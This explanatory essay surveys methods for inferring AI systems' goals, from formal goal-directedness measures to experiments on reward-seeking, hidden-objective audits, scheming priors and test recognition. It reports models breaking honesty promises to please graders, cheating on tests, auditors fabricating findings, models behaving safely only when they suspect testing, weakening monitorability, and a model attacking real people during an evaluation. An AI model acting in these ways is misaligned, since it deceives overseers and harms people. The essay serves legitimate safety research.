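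Other contrived explanations fail too. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well, including the simplest one. If we claim that the robot is trying to avoid the mail room but is anti-rational, almost any policy achieves that goal better than the robot does, including very simple ones. This test can therefore distinguish a goal from its opposite, which a simplicity prior alone could not do. It relies on a reasonable assumption about the planner, that an agent is good at achieving its goal.

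A commenter objected to the definition because adding a short wrapper can turn any policy into a reward that the policy optimises. Kosoy replied that even a small overhead isn't good enough, because the goal has to be much simpler than the policy. Asked how that could ever happen, Kosoy answered that the contrived reward is never much simpler but other rewards can be, which is why they rank higher under the definition.

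But if complexity means only description length, the best policy for a goal is hardly more complex than the goal and beliefs together, because "the best policy for this goal, given these beliefs" already describes it. Kosoy's first solution was to have C combine the length of the program with the time and memory it needs, both when it runs and when it is being prepared (for a neural network, trained). A program that finds the best action by trying every possibility may be short, but it is very slow. C uses the logarithm of time, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program.

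Kosoy later noticed that description length is enough after all if the beliefs can be uncomputable, as the full simplicity prior is, because no program can then carry out the instruction to find the best policy. But a perfectly goal-directed policy in this version can't run on any computer, so the version that counts computing resources is more relevant to real machines.

Changing the programming language changes g by at most a constant, so if g is much larger than that constant, observers using different languages will agree that the system is goal-directed. But nobody has a practical way to calculate g, which would require comparing the system with every simpler policy that might do as well. Kosoy listed this difficulty as an open problem.

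### Do intelligent agents have determinate goals?

Kosoy conjectures, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a nearly determinate goal and beliefs. Suppose an agent has a very high g for its real goal U and beliefs ζ, and an equally high g for some other pair. According to the conjecture, a machine that acted optimally for the other pair would also achieve U almost as well as possible. For any small loss on U that we are willing to accept, a high enough g should guarantee that the machine loses no more than that.

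A commenter objected that this would not identify U, because two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the purpose was to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which doesn't require knowing the goal exactly. If the agent is already perfect, we can copy it. Kosoy hoped for a result about agents that do as well as their limited computing power allows, so that a more powerful machine could use their behaviour to achieve the same goal better.

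This would be very useful because it would avoid many of the harmless ties between reward functions while ruling out the harmful ones. But Kosoy added in the same reply that the formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work. The definition gives a good reason to reject policy-encoding rewards, but no theorem yet shows that the goals that satisfy it will lead to the same actions.

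### Measuring goal-directedness without a prior

Shimi tried to find quantities that an observer could calculate from a system's complete behaviour. One of them compared how well a goal predicts the system's actions with how well a simple mechanical model does. But another researcher pointed out that the formula for scoring a goal's predictions gave results that depended on how the goal was written down. Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1, and a robot chooses the worse one. The formula gives an error of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 8 to both values leaves the robot's preferences unchanged but reduces the error to 0.1. Shimi accepted that many other formulas would have captured the same intuitions.

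MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that doesn't have this problem. For each level of success that an agent could have at a goal, they find the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these are the softmax policies of causal maximum-entropy IRL, with a different rationality parameter α for each level of success. The score is

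MEG(π) = maximum over α of the average total of [log π_α(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where MEG stands for maximum-entropy goal-directedness, π_α is the softmax policy for the goal, and n is the number of available actions. The total is over all the system's choices, and the average is over the situations and actions that its real policy π produces. The score therefore shows how much better the goal predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it makes no difference.

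In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. This mouse scores 0.19, while one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A robot that goes to the mail room nine times in ten scores 0.37 per choice. Over 20 choices that totals about 7.4, which means the robot's behaviour is about 1,600 times as probable if it has the goal as it is if the robot chooses by coin toss.

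If the observer doesn't know the goal, the MEG score is the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class. This method uses no prior over the goals in that class and no penalty for complexity, so it is a form of likelihood-only inference. It also compares each goal only with chance, not with the hypothesis that the system is a mere mechanism. So if the mail room is always on the left, a machine built to turn left will get the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of reaching the mail room.

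If the rooms swap places at random, the same machine scores 0 for the goal of reaching the mail room, which is more sensible. But it still scores 0.69 for the goal of ending up on the left, so the observer has to decide whether ending up on the left could be a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables matters a great deal. If utility functions can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one of those functions rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very informative. They instead use utility functions that depend on other variables, such as the state of the environment, and mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. Excluding actions is simpler than adding a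 penalty, but it has the same effect as giving every goal about actions a prior of zero.

A system that does as badly as possible at a goal also scores as high as one that does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. They suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would assume that agents pursue their goals competently.

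### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent has to travel from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In one experiment, they used the best policies for goal regions of different sizes and calculated both the score for the real reward and the highest score they could find for any reward represented by a small neural network.

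| Squares in the goal region | Score for the real reward | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward was generally lower when the goal was easier to reach, because success is then weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The best score found hardly changed, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal region, and a reward for only those squares predicts that behaviour better than the real reward does. An observer who chose the goal with the highest score would therefore conclude that the agent wanted something narrower than it did. In the first row, the best score found is lower than the real reward's score, which suggests the search missed the best answer. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

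In the other experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes moved at random. With random moves 10 per cent of the time, the real reward scored only 2.4, while the best score found was 26.1. At 50 per cent, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. Both fell towards zero as the behaviour became more random, which is reassuring, but the size of the gap is less reassuring. The gap probably arose because softmax makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, such as stepping off the cliff, extremely improbable, whereas this agent made them as readily as harmless ones. The network could fit a reward that penalised those mistakes less. So even without any prior over goals, an observer using this measure could infer the wrong goal because of a wrong assumption about the planner.

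MacDermott and colleagues also show that if a robot's choices can affect its electricity supply only through the mail it delivers, the robot will appear at least as goal-directed towards deliveries as towards electricity. This helps an observer who can't wait to see the long-term consequences, because some evidence of the goal will appear earlier. But a high score for deliveries doesn't show that the robot values them for their own sake, since they may be only a means to electricity. To find out, the observer would have to break the connection between the two, as in the interventions of *Discovering Agents*. MacDermott and colleagues' basic measure uses only the situations in which they observe the system, and they leave an extension to interventions for future work.

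### Can the answer be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with cases where the goal is out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering at random. MEG gives both mice a score of 0. That is reasonable for a measure of evidence, since neither mouse's behaviour is evidence of an interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent.

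Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Our robot may be trying to reach the mail room, or to reach it before noon. An afternoon trip could distinguish those two goals, but the observer will always have left finer distinctions untested, and the measure can compare only the descriptions that someone gives it.

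They also point out that the method models a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Calculating the best response to every possible strategy quickly becomes impractical, which is a problem when studying AI agents that work with or against each other.

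Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call their probability subjective and say it depends on the observer's background knowledge. Some answers can still be better than others, because two observers who disagree about whether the robot really has a goal can check whose description better predicts its next hundred trips.

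Predicting an AI system's ordinary behaviour well may not be enough for safety. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as AI systems become more capable, success at a task becomes weaker evidence that their goals are the intended ones, because a system with other goals may find it useful to behave well. The paper therefore examines the systems' internal representations as well as their behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues also hope to extend their measure to utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states.

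## What have attempts on real AI systems found?

MacDermott and colleagues knew the real goal of the agent in their grid because they had calculated its policy from a reward. Developers who train a neural network also choose the reward, but the network can learn to pursue a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In new situations the agent still acts competently, but towards a goal its developers did not intend.

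### Two goals that fit the same training

In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. They rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case in medicine, where a program trained to find pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image.

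In training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" predicted the same moves, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1 on every level. An observer learns more about which of these goals the system has from one level with the coin somewhere else than from any number of training levels. The same problem arose with the robot whose charger stood next to the mail room throughout training.

But the researchers could build that level only because they had already thought of the second goal. Their test also couldn't distinguish between some other goals. An agent that runs past the coin may have the goal of moving right or of reaching the wall at the end, and telling those apart would require another kind of level.

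### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict from a description of an agent's training which goal it will pursue. Their agents see a picture of a small maze and earn a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, minus a small penalty for each step. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained 96 copies of these agents on a second object. They tested each of the 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, using 100 mazes per pair, and counted how often it reached each object first.

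The agents had not been trained to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chose by softmax. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that the agents had stable preferences, but weaker evidence for softmax, because the test didn't measure how much more often the object was chosen.

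The agents' preferences depended on all of their training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, as is common for this type of image network. Agents that had learned to value a shape in the first stage still valued it after training on something else. If the old and new goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the goal object towards a target T. In the simplest version, where the agent never confuses one feature with another, training to completion changes each feature of the goal object by

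rise in the feature's value = (T − V) × k / [sum of k over the goal object's features]

where V is the object's value before that stage of training and k measures how easily the network learns the feature. For example, suppose T is 5, and k is 4 for shapes and 1 for colours. We train our delivery robot to go to a door marked with a red cross, and later retrain it to go to a door marked with a red ring.

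| Feature | Value after red cross | Value after red cross, then red ring | Value after red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

After the first stage, the robot values a black cross at 4 and a red ring at 1, so under softmax it prefers the cross by odds of about 20 to 1. After both stages, it values a red ring at 5 and a red cross at 5.8. It would therefore choose the cross, its old goal, over the ring by about 2.2 to 1, although its latest training rewarded only the ring. An observer who knew about only that latest stage would expect it to prefer the ring.

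The real model also allows for confusion between features. Brown and Young fitted its 57 adjustable numbers to a larger set of 298 agents, some of them trained with a distracting object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that considered only the last stage did worse than the full model, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. So in these mazes an observer needs to know everything the agent trained on, but gains little from knowing the order.

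These predictions can serve as a prior over goals, and unlike most of the priors in earlier sections, they have been checked against the agents' later behaviour. But Brown and Young needed many agents with similar training to calibrate the model, and a company that trains a few very large models doesn't have such a set. They used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each agent. They also assumed that every goal is a sum of values for listed colours and shapes, so the model can't represent a robot that wants crosses only when they are red.

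### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

A language model's actions are the tokens (words or word fragments) it produces, and its policy gives the probability of each possible next token after any text. Developers can read these probabilities directly, without sampling error, for any prompt they try, but they still have to infer the reward.

Many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If this training reaches its optimum, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

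π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the model before RLHF, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turning the formula round gives

R(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + v(x)

where v can be any function of the prompt. For example, suppose that RLHF raises a model's chance of refusing a request from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers its chance of complying from 0.9 to 0.7. With β = 1, refusing must have earned about 1.35 more than complying. As at the one-choice fork, the observer can't tell whether training rewarded refusal or punished compliance.

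Without further assumptions, this reward is only another description of how training changed the model's answers. To learn something that applies to new prompts, an observer has to restrict the reward, for example by requiring one moderately sized network to produce it for every prompt. That restriction is a prior, with the usual advantages and risks. In 2024, Joselowitz and colleagues applied IRL to small language models that had been trained with RLHF to produce less toxic text. They too found that the rewards were not fully identifiable.

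*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. It notes that RLHF relies on reward models trained on limited data, and that even training against fixed, checkable rules doesn't reveal what objective a model has internalised. Its method infers a posterior over reward functions, tracks how much it narrows as evidence comes in, and then uses the inferred reward in RLHF to see how the resulting model behaves.

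Tracking how much the posterior narrows is a sensible way to measure ambiguity, because it separates uncertainty that more data can remove from uncertainty that it can't. At the one-choice fork, suppose the observer's prior for each room's reward is an independent Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. With unlimited trips, the observer learns the exact gap between the two rewards but nothing about their sum. The standard deviation for each room falls to 0.71 and stays there, so the observer can see that different rewards still fit the choices equally well. However, a posterior can also be narrow because the prior was narrow or because the observer assumed the wrong planner, so narrowing alone doesn't show that the answer is right.

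Training another model on the inferred reward is a stronger test than checking how well the reward fits old data. If the new model behaves badly, the reward was wrong or incomplete. If it behaves like the original model, the reward is good enough for imitation in the situations tested, though any other reward that explained the original behaviour equally well would also have passed.

### Tests that make two goals predict different actions

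Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, designed an experiment to distinguish a model that tries to do what its developers want from one that tries to get a high score from the automated grader that scores its outputs during training. The two behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

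To separate the two, they change what the model believes. They have a language model write thousands of false documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a world in which the grader prefers one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. One copy of the model trains on these documents, and a second copy trains on documents in which the preferences are swapped. Each party's preference takes about 4,600 documents. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses a given style. Their measure is

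gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

This procedure works by changing the likelihoods. Suppose a trip counter grades our robot, and until now going to the mail room has both earned it a good grade and been what its owner wanted. Our priors are 0.1 that it goes there to follow the counter, 0.6 that it does so to follow its owner, and 0.3 that it does so out of habit. Under all three explanations, the robot goes to the mail room nine times in ten, so watching it go there doesn't change their probabilities.

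Now we convince one copy of the robot that the counter rewards trips to the mail room while the owner wants it at the charger. We convince another copy that the reverse is true. Each explanation still has the same prior, but they now predict different trips.

| | Follows counter | Follows owner | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of mail room when only the counter rewards it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
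| Posterior after that trip | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood of charger when only the counter rewards it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Posterior after both trips | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The first copy alone would have left habit as the best explanation. The second copy largely rules out habit, because a robot that always goes to the mail room wouldn't have gone to the charger. So two trips are enough to make following the counter the leading explanation, even with a low prior.

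The documents have to describe both parties and state that the two disagree, because otherwise a model can infer that they agree. When Højmark and colleagues first described only one party, the models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party it was. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, and adopted the style. A model whose goal is to help users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

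They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct party for all three.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its capabilities, which included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, while the gaps between other pairs of parties changed much less. The clearest result came from a task in which the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise.

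| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The drop to 9 per cent shows that the late version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. It already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before training on any documents, so that figure alone would suggest that the model just likes finishing tasks.

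Højmark and colleagues separately tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This reasoning requires the documents to change the model's beliefs without changing its goals. Training on millions of words about graders could make a model care about them, in which case the experiment would create some of the reward-seeking it measures. Højmark and colleagues guarded against this by describing only what each party prefers, never how AI models respond, and by balancing the number and tone of the documents. But on the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The documents evidently changed more than one belief, probably by making honesty more salient. An effect common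 to both copies can't by itself produce the gap between them, but it could widen or narrow it.

The results also apply only to the tasks tested and may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after training on automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers, though it doesn't contradict the o3 result, since Olmo 3 was trained differently.

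Even a large gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. It may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish these cases. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how people who first saw o3's reasoning often thought it wanted only reward in the current task, and so found it less worrying. The commenter thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". This seems right, because under both explanations the model will please the grader as long as the grader can affect it, and they differ mainly in what it does afterwards.

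### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test how well people infer a hidden goal by planting one in a model and asking others to find it. Anthropic did this in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Its researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things they score highly by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

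The teams with access to the training data had an advantage that fits the Bayesian account. The data contained documents about the flaws of reward models, which gave anyone who found them good reason to raise the prior of an otherwise strange goal. The team without the data would have had to think of that goal unaided before it could design a test for it. But its single failure doesn't show that behaviour alone could never have revealed the objective.

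Language models can now do some of this auditing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, to question other models that had secret instructions to behave in a certain way. When they rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying the hidden behaviour, it learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. It was more reliable to have a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one.

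They also had to train the auditor on models with nothing hidden, because otherwise it made too many false accusations. An auditor trained only on models with something hidden learns, in effect, a prior of 1 that there is something to find. The best version used models with nothing hidden for half of its training. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger model Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false accusations stayed at 99.6 out of 100.

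The proportion of models in real use that have no hidden goal is unknown. Suppose an auditor catches 70 per cent of models with a hidden goal and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the others. If half of all models have a hidden goal, an accusation is correct 93 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred does, it is correct 12 per cent of the time. Someone reading the auditor's report therefore needs a prior for how common hidden goals are, even if the auditor performed well by the standards of its training.

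These exercises may also be easier than the real problem, because a secret instruction is a short text that the target can follow or repeat, whereas a goal that comes out of training may have no short description. Rosu and Wang's auditor also succeeded on targets whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning. However, they cite AuditBench, a 2026 set of test cases on which existing auditing systems largely failed against models trained to resist auditing.

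### Using knowledge of training as a prior

If a system's behaviour is consistent with two different goals, a developer can ask which one training was more likely to produce. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed one way to do this in 2025, called the behavioural selection model. They treat a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside it that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A developer can therefore estimate how probable a motivation is by asking how well a network with that motivation would have scored in training.

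This rules out many goals, such as a wish to fail at every task, but several others would also have led to high scores. The model might want to do its tasks, want reward, or be a schemer, which seeks reward during training as a means to a long-term goal of its own. To choose between these, the developer has to consider which goals are likely to arise and which are simple enough to last.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives an argument of this kind. A fitness-seeker is a model whose goal is whatever makes training or deployment favour it, such as reward. Schemers and fitness-seekers both have a single goal that applies in every situation, which might help either to emerge. But a schemer also needs reasoning about when to stop seeking reward. Training never uses that reasoning, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that training removes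 unused reasoning faster than it removes anything else, and a schemer might keep its extra reasoning if that reasoning is barely a disadvantage in training.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training will favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when starting probability and task variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability can therefore be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor.

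Starting tendencies matter most when the reward doesn't distinguish between two behaviours. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, an AI can complete a task in two ways that earn the same reward, and training can strengthen whichever way it used more often at the start. So two motivations that earn equal rewards may not remain as common as they were before training.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the most direct test of such forecasts on a language model. It borrows an equation from population genetics, where a gene spreads according to how common it is and how much it helps its carriers. The report treats a behaviour of the model as the gene and the extra reward it earns as the advantage. In the textbook form of the equation, the log odds of a behaviour change by a fixed amount in each round of training. Suppose one kind of misbehaviour appears in 0.1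 per cent of runs and its log odds rise by 0.05 per round, while another appears in 30 per cent and its log odds fall by 0.05 per round. After 138 rounds, the initially rare one will appear in half of all runs and the initially common one in about 0.04 per cent.

Beam's developers measured the behaviours at the start of reinforcement learning and fitted the speed of learning to one training run. Using that speed, they could predict whether training under different reward functions would make a given misbehaviour more or less common. They found that the starting model helps to predict later behaviour, but that training can greatly change how common a behaviour is, so the starting rate isn't enough on its own.

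Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called "trait selection decomposition", which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the framework on several training pipelines.

The main objection to using these forecasts as a prior over goals is that hardly anyone has tested them for that purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues themselves write that qualitative arguments currently dominate discussion of how traits change. Toy models show what follows from their assumptions, but a real network may not satisfy those assumptions. Brown and Young tested predictions about goals, but only in mazes.

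The evidence from Beam is also limited to behaviours that a grader can detect, and a grader can't detect a goal directly. If a helpful model and a schemer give the same answers in training, those answers have the same frequency and earn the same reward, so an equation about behaviours can't show which motivation produced them. Distinguishing the motivations would require their starting frequencies, which nobody knows how to measure.

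A training-based prior is still better than treating all goals as equally likely. It uses facts the developer has, such as which tasks earned reward, and it makes some testable predictions. For example, if the prior implies that more varied training produces more reward-seeking, developers can check by comparing models with more and less varied training in contrastive tests. At present, it seems reasonable to use such arguments to decide which goals to test for, but much less reasonable to use them to dismiss a dangerous goal without testing.

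### When the model recognises the test

All of these tests assume that a model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. If it can tell situations that look like tests from those that look real, testing shows only how it acts when a situation looks like a test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models in controlled environments can learn to appear safe only in test-like situations, sometimes while their ordinary scores stay the same or improve.

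Suppose a robot bound for the mail room turns left 90 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone is watching. A robot bound for the charger turns left 20 per cent of the time when it thinks nobody is watching, but imitates the mail-room robot when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test on nine inspected trips in ten, it turns left on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83 per cent of them. A left turn then favours the mail room by only 1.08 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 if the robot never suspects a test, so it takes about 19 left turns to provide as much evidence as one would in that case. If the robot always suspects a test, left turns provide no evidence about where it is going.

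Recent models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from recognising almost no tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted while reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. But a model can consider that it might be in a test without being confident of it or acting differently as a result. To know how much the test results are worth, we would also need to know how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and there are fewer such cases to examine when it suspects tests more often.

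Developers can also have another AI system monitor a model's actions and written reasoning while it works, but this is getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

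A model may also notice more than its written reasoning shows. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, changing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This shows that the representation affected what the model did, which a correlation alone would not show.

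Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good goals if the model might be acting for its examiners. Bad behaviour can be more informative, even when the model reasons that nothing in the test is real. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

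Observers can try to make tests more realistic, but models may also get better at recognising them. Another option is to change a model's beliefs through training. Højmark and colleagues used training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test. In some of their examples, a model chose what users preferred because it thought graders would reward that choice, so an observer who saw only the choice would have counted it as evidence of good intentions. They suggest that the same technique could measure other traits that test recognition normally obscures. For instance, developers could train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about whether a certain kind of task is ever a test, then give both copies that task. A difference in behaviour would show how much the belief matters, provided the training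 had changed the belief without changing the model's goals.
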